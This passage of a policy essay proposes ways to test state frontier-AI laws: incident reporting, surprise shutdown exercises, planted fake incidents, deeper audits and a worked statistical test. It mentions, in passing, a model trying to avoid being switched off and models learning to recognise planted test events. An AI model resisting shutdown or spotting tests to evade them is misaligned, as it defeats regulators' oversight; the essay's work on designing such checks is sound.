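| Annual independent audit | Not required | Not required | From 2028 |

The three laws' staggered dates are less useful to researchers than such dates usually are. Researchers would normally compare places where a rule applies with places where it does not yet apply, but here the same few companies have to follow all three laws, and they run the same models everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the shared template a de facto national standard. If incidents fell in 2027, nobody could tell whether New York's law, Illinois's law or better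 models had caused the fall.

Smaller comparisons are more promising. For example, states could compare the reports a developer files on the same incident. The developer may report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California up to 12 days later. If the earlier report gives victims time to react and the later one adds the cause, the states should require both. The comparison fails if developers send all three states the same text on the third day, or if no incident meets the narrow definition. The states would also have to share the reports, and Illinois's list of permitted recipients doesn't clearly include regulators in other states.

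The Illinois audits allow a stronger comparison. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors check compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. A second team could measure how well each developer meets both sets of duties in 2027 and again in 2028. If compliance improves only for the audited duties, the audits are a more likely cause than a general improvement in the industry. The two sets of duties aren't fully separate, since a framework has to cover how the company responds to incidents. The comparison also needs figures from 2027, so someone has to start collecting them almost immediately.

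### Emergency exercises

Governments can already get a frontier model taken offline. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. That episode is weak evidence about whether governments could do the same in an emergency, when minutes may matter and the model may be running only inside the company.

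An exercise can measure how long a developer takes to stop a model after a regulator orders it to. Observers record when the right person receives the order, when that person decides and when the last copy stops. If the agents take 100 actions a minute in total, they take 1,000 more actions when the developer needs ten minutes to stop them, and 30,000 when it needs five hours. The developer can start with a test copy of the model so that no customer loses service.

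Illinois could run a very cheap version of this exercise in January. Its law requires each large developer to give the state a first, second and third contact person, and officials could phone them at 3 a.m. on a public holiday. If nobody answers, the state could postpone any more elaborate exercise until the developer fixes that.

Exercises announced in advance mostly measure how a company performs at its best. Even a surprise exercise on a cooperative model does not show what would happen with a model that tried to avoid being switched off.

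### Planted events

Testers can also plant a fake incident to see whether a developer notices and reports it. They might add realistic records to the developer's logs that make it look as if an agent entered another company's system. They then check whether monitoring flags the records, staff pass on the warning and the regulator receives a report. Fake records are safer than a real rogue agent, but they don't show how the developer's models behave.

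Planted events are useful mainly because they make a developer's other reports easier to interpret. Suppose a developer catches 45 of 50 planted events, or 90%, and reports 18 real ones. If real events are as easy to notice as planted ones, there were probably about 20. If the developer instead catches only five of the 50 and reports no real events, the regulator learns almost nothing about its safety.

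The current state laws don't provide for this. Their definition of a critical safety incident excludes deception within an evaluation designed to produce it, and a planted event can't kill or injure anyone, so a developer would be right not to report it. A law would need a separate clause making planted events reportable. One official at the regulator should know about each event in advance so the state doesn't send an emergency team. The developer should also keep the records out of its training data, or later models may learn to recognise them.

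### Trials of deeper audits

Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to try the two highest assurance levels early, although neither is feasible as a complete audit yet. Such a trial could show whether deeper access changes an auditor's conclusions. Two teams would examine the same developer in the same month, one with ordinary access and one with much more, and each would write up its findings before seeing the other's. If the team with more access finds nothing new, the extra access may not be worth the security risk.

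The highest audit level is supposed to rule out serious deception, and testers could check directly whether it does. With the regulator's agreement, a few employees would hide ten false claims in the evidence for the auditors to find. If the auditors found only three, the method wouldn't be ready. Even finding all ten would be encouraging but inconclusive, since a company that wanted to deceive its auditors might hide false claims better.

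A trial could also test whether the state or the developer should choose the auditor. Illinois bans payments that depend on an audit's results, a rule similar to Gujarat's flat fees, but developers will still choose and pay their own auditors. The state could instead assign each developer's auditor every other year, using a lottery to decide which developers start with an assigned one. A second team would count the faults that each auditor missed. Six developers over four years would give 12 audits by assigned auditors and 12 by chosen ones, enough to detect only a large difference.

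### Review dates

A review date forces the legislature to look at a rule again, but the review is only as good as the evidence collected by then. Illinois requires its emergency agency to report every year from 1 January 2029, with any recommended changes to the law. By that date the state will have two years of incident reports and at most one round of audits.

It also matters what happens to a rule if legislators do nothing. A busy session or a lobbying campaign could end a working safeguard that expires unless renewed, while a bad rule that continues until repealed may last for decades. Legislators could also write a stricter or simpler version into the original law, to take effect automatically if the first version fails its test. New York has some flexibility without new legislation because its amended law gives the Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, according to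 Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* adds that fees on developers will pay for the new office within that department, which must publish an annual report on AI safety.

### California's announcement of 18 November

California may soon have the powers that several of these tests require. On 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals, and each would make some kind of test possible:

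| Recommendation | Test it could allow | What the law would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline standards that the state sets for all AI companies | A lottery for the order in which smaller companies join | A phased start |
| Independent testing during training, development and deployment | Planted events and trials of deeper audits | Access that developers can't restrict |
| Wider incident reporting | A trial of the adapted incident trigger | A duty to report planted events |
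| Verified shutdown protocols, and state power to order an immediate shutdown | Surprise exercises | A maximum time for shutting down |
| Power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input | Checks on whether developers stay below the cap | An agreed measure of how much research the AI does |

A lottery among smaller companies would have enough participants for a proper experiment, but it would mostly show whether the standards are clear and affordable. The legislator would have to ask again whether the result applies to frontier developers. The cap is the hardest proposal to evaluate because no test could show how many disasters it prevented, though inspectors might be able to tell whether companies obey it.

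These are recommendations, so developers don't have to follow them yet, and the governor's list sets no review dates. Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation. Newsom also signed two related laws in September, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). SB 813 sets up a system for certifying organisations that assess AI models for risk, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws could supply people to run the tests, but certifying testers doesn't oblige developers to give them access.

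### One test from claim to measurement

Part of the adapted incident trigger, for example, requires a developer to report within 72 hours of having notice that one of its agents has acted on an outside system without authority, or that somebody has copied a model's weights. The claim is that frontier developers under this rule will notice and report the great majority of such events, provided their monitoring covers internal use as well as released products.

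The test would work as follows, with six developers:

1. Before the duty begins, testers plant 50 events at each developer and record how many the staff notice.
2. During the first year of the duty, they plant another 50, with 25 of each kind, on random dates that include nights and holidays.
3. An event counts as reported if an accurate report arrives within a week, which allows four days to notice it and three to report it.
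4. A developer fails if it misses ten or more of the 50 events, or seven or more of either kind.
5. The rule fails if two or more developers fail.

The regulator publishes these limits before anyone plants an event. A developer that really reports 90% of both kinds would pass about 97% of the time, and one that reports only 70% would pass less than 4% of the time. Ten events would be too few, because the 70% developer would pass 38% of the time if the limit were two misses. The separate limit for each kind catches a company that monitors its agents well but barely protects its weights. The last step allows for one failure because, even if all six developers report 90% of events, there is an 18% chance that at least one fails by bad luck, but a less than 2% chance that two or more do.

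These calculations assume that one missed event doesn't make the next more likely. A monitoring system that breaks for a month could miss several in a row, so testers should spread the events over the year and record the reason for each miss.

The reasons also show where the chain from rule to result broke, as in mechanism mapping, and the law can fix the response to each in advance:

| Why developers missed most of the events | Change to the rule |
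|---|---|
| Staff never noticed them | Set a minimum standard for monitoring and have an independent auditor check it |
| Staff noticed but thought the rule didn't apply | Add clearer examples of reportable events |
| Managers knew the rule applied and stayed silent | Raise the penalty and extend whistleblower protection |
| Reports arrived late | Require someone on duty at all hours with authority to file |

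A pass wouldn't prove that the rule had improved monitoring. If developers noticed 90% of the planted events both before and after the duty began, the rule didn't help them notice more, though it may have made them report more. The result would also stop being valid after a major change to the monitoring or to the models being monitored. Throughout the year, testers should search random samples of the real logs, in case a developer has learned to recognise planted events and misses real ones.

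The same 50 events can test the regulator, as long as the analysts who read the reports don't know which events are fake. The state could count how many led an analyst to call the developer within a day. If only ten did, the state would need to hire more analysts before requiring more reports.
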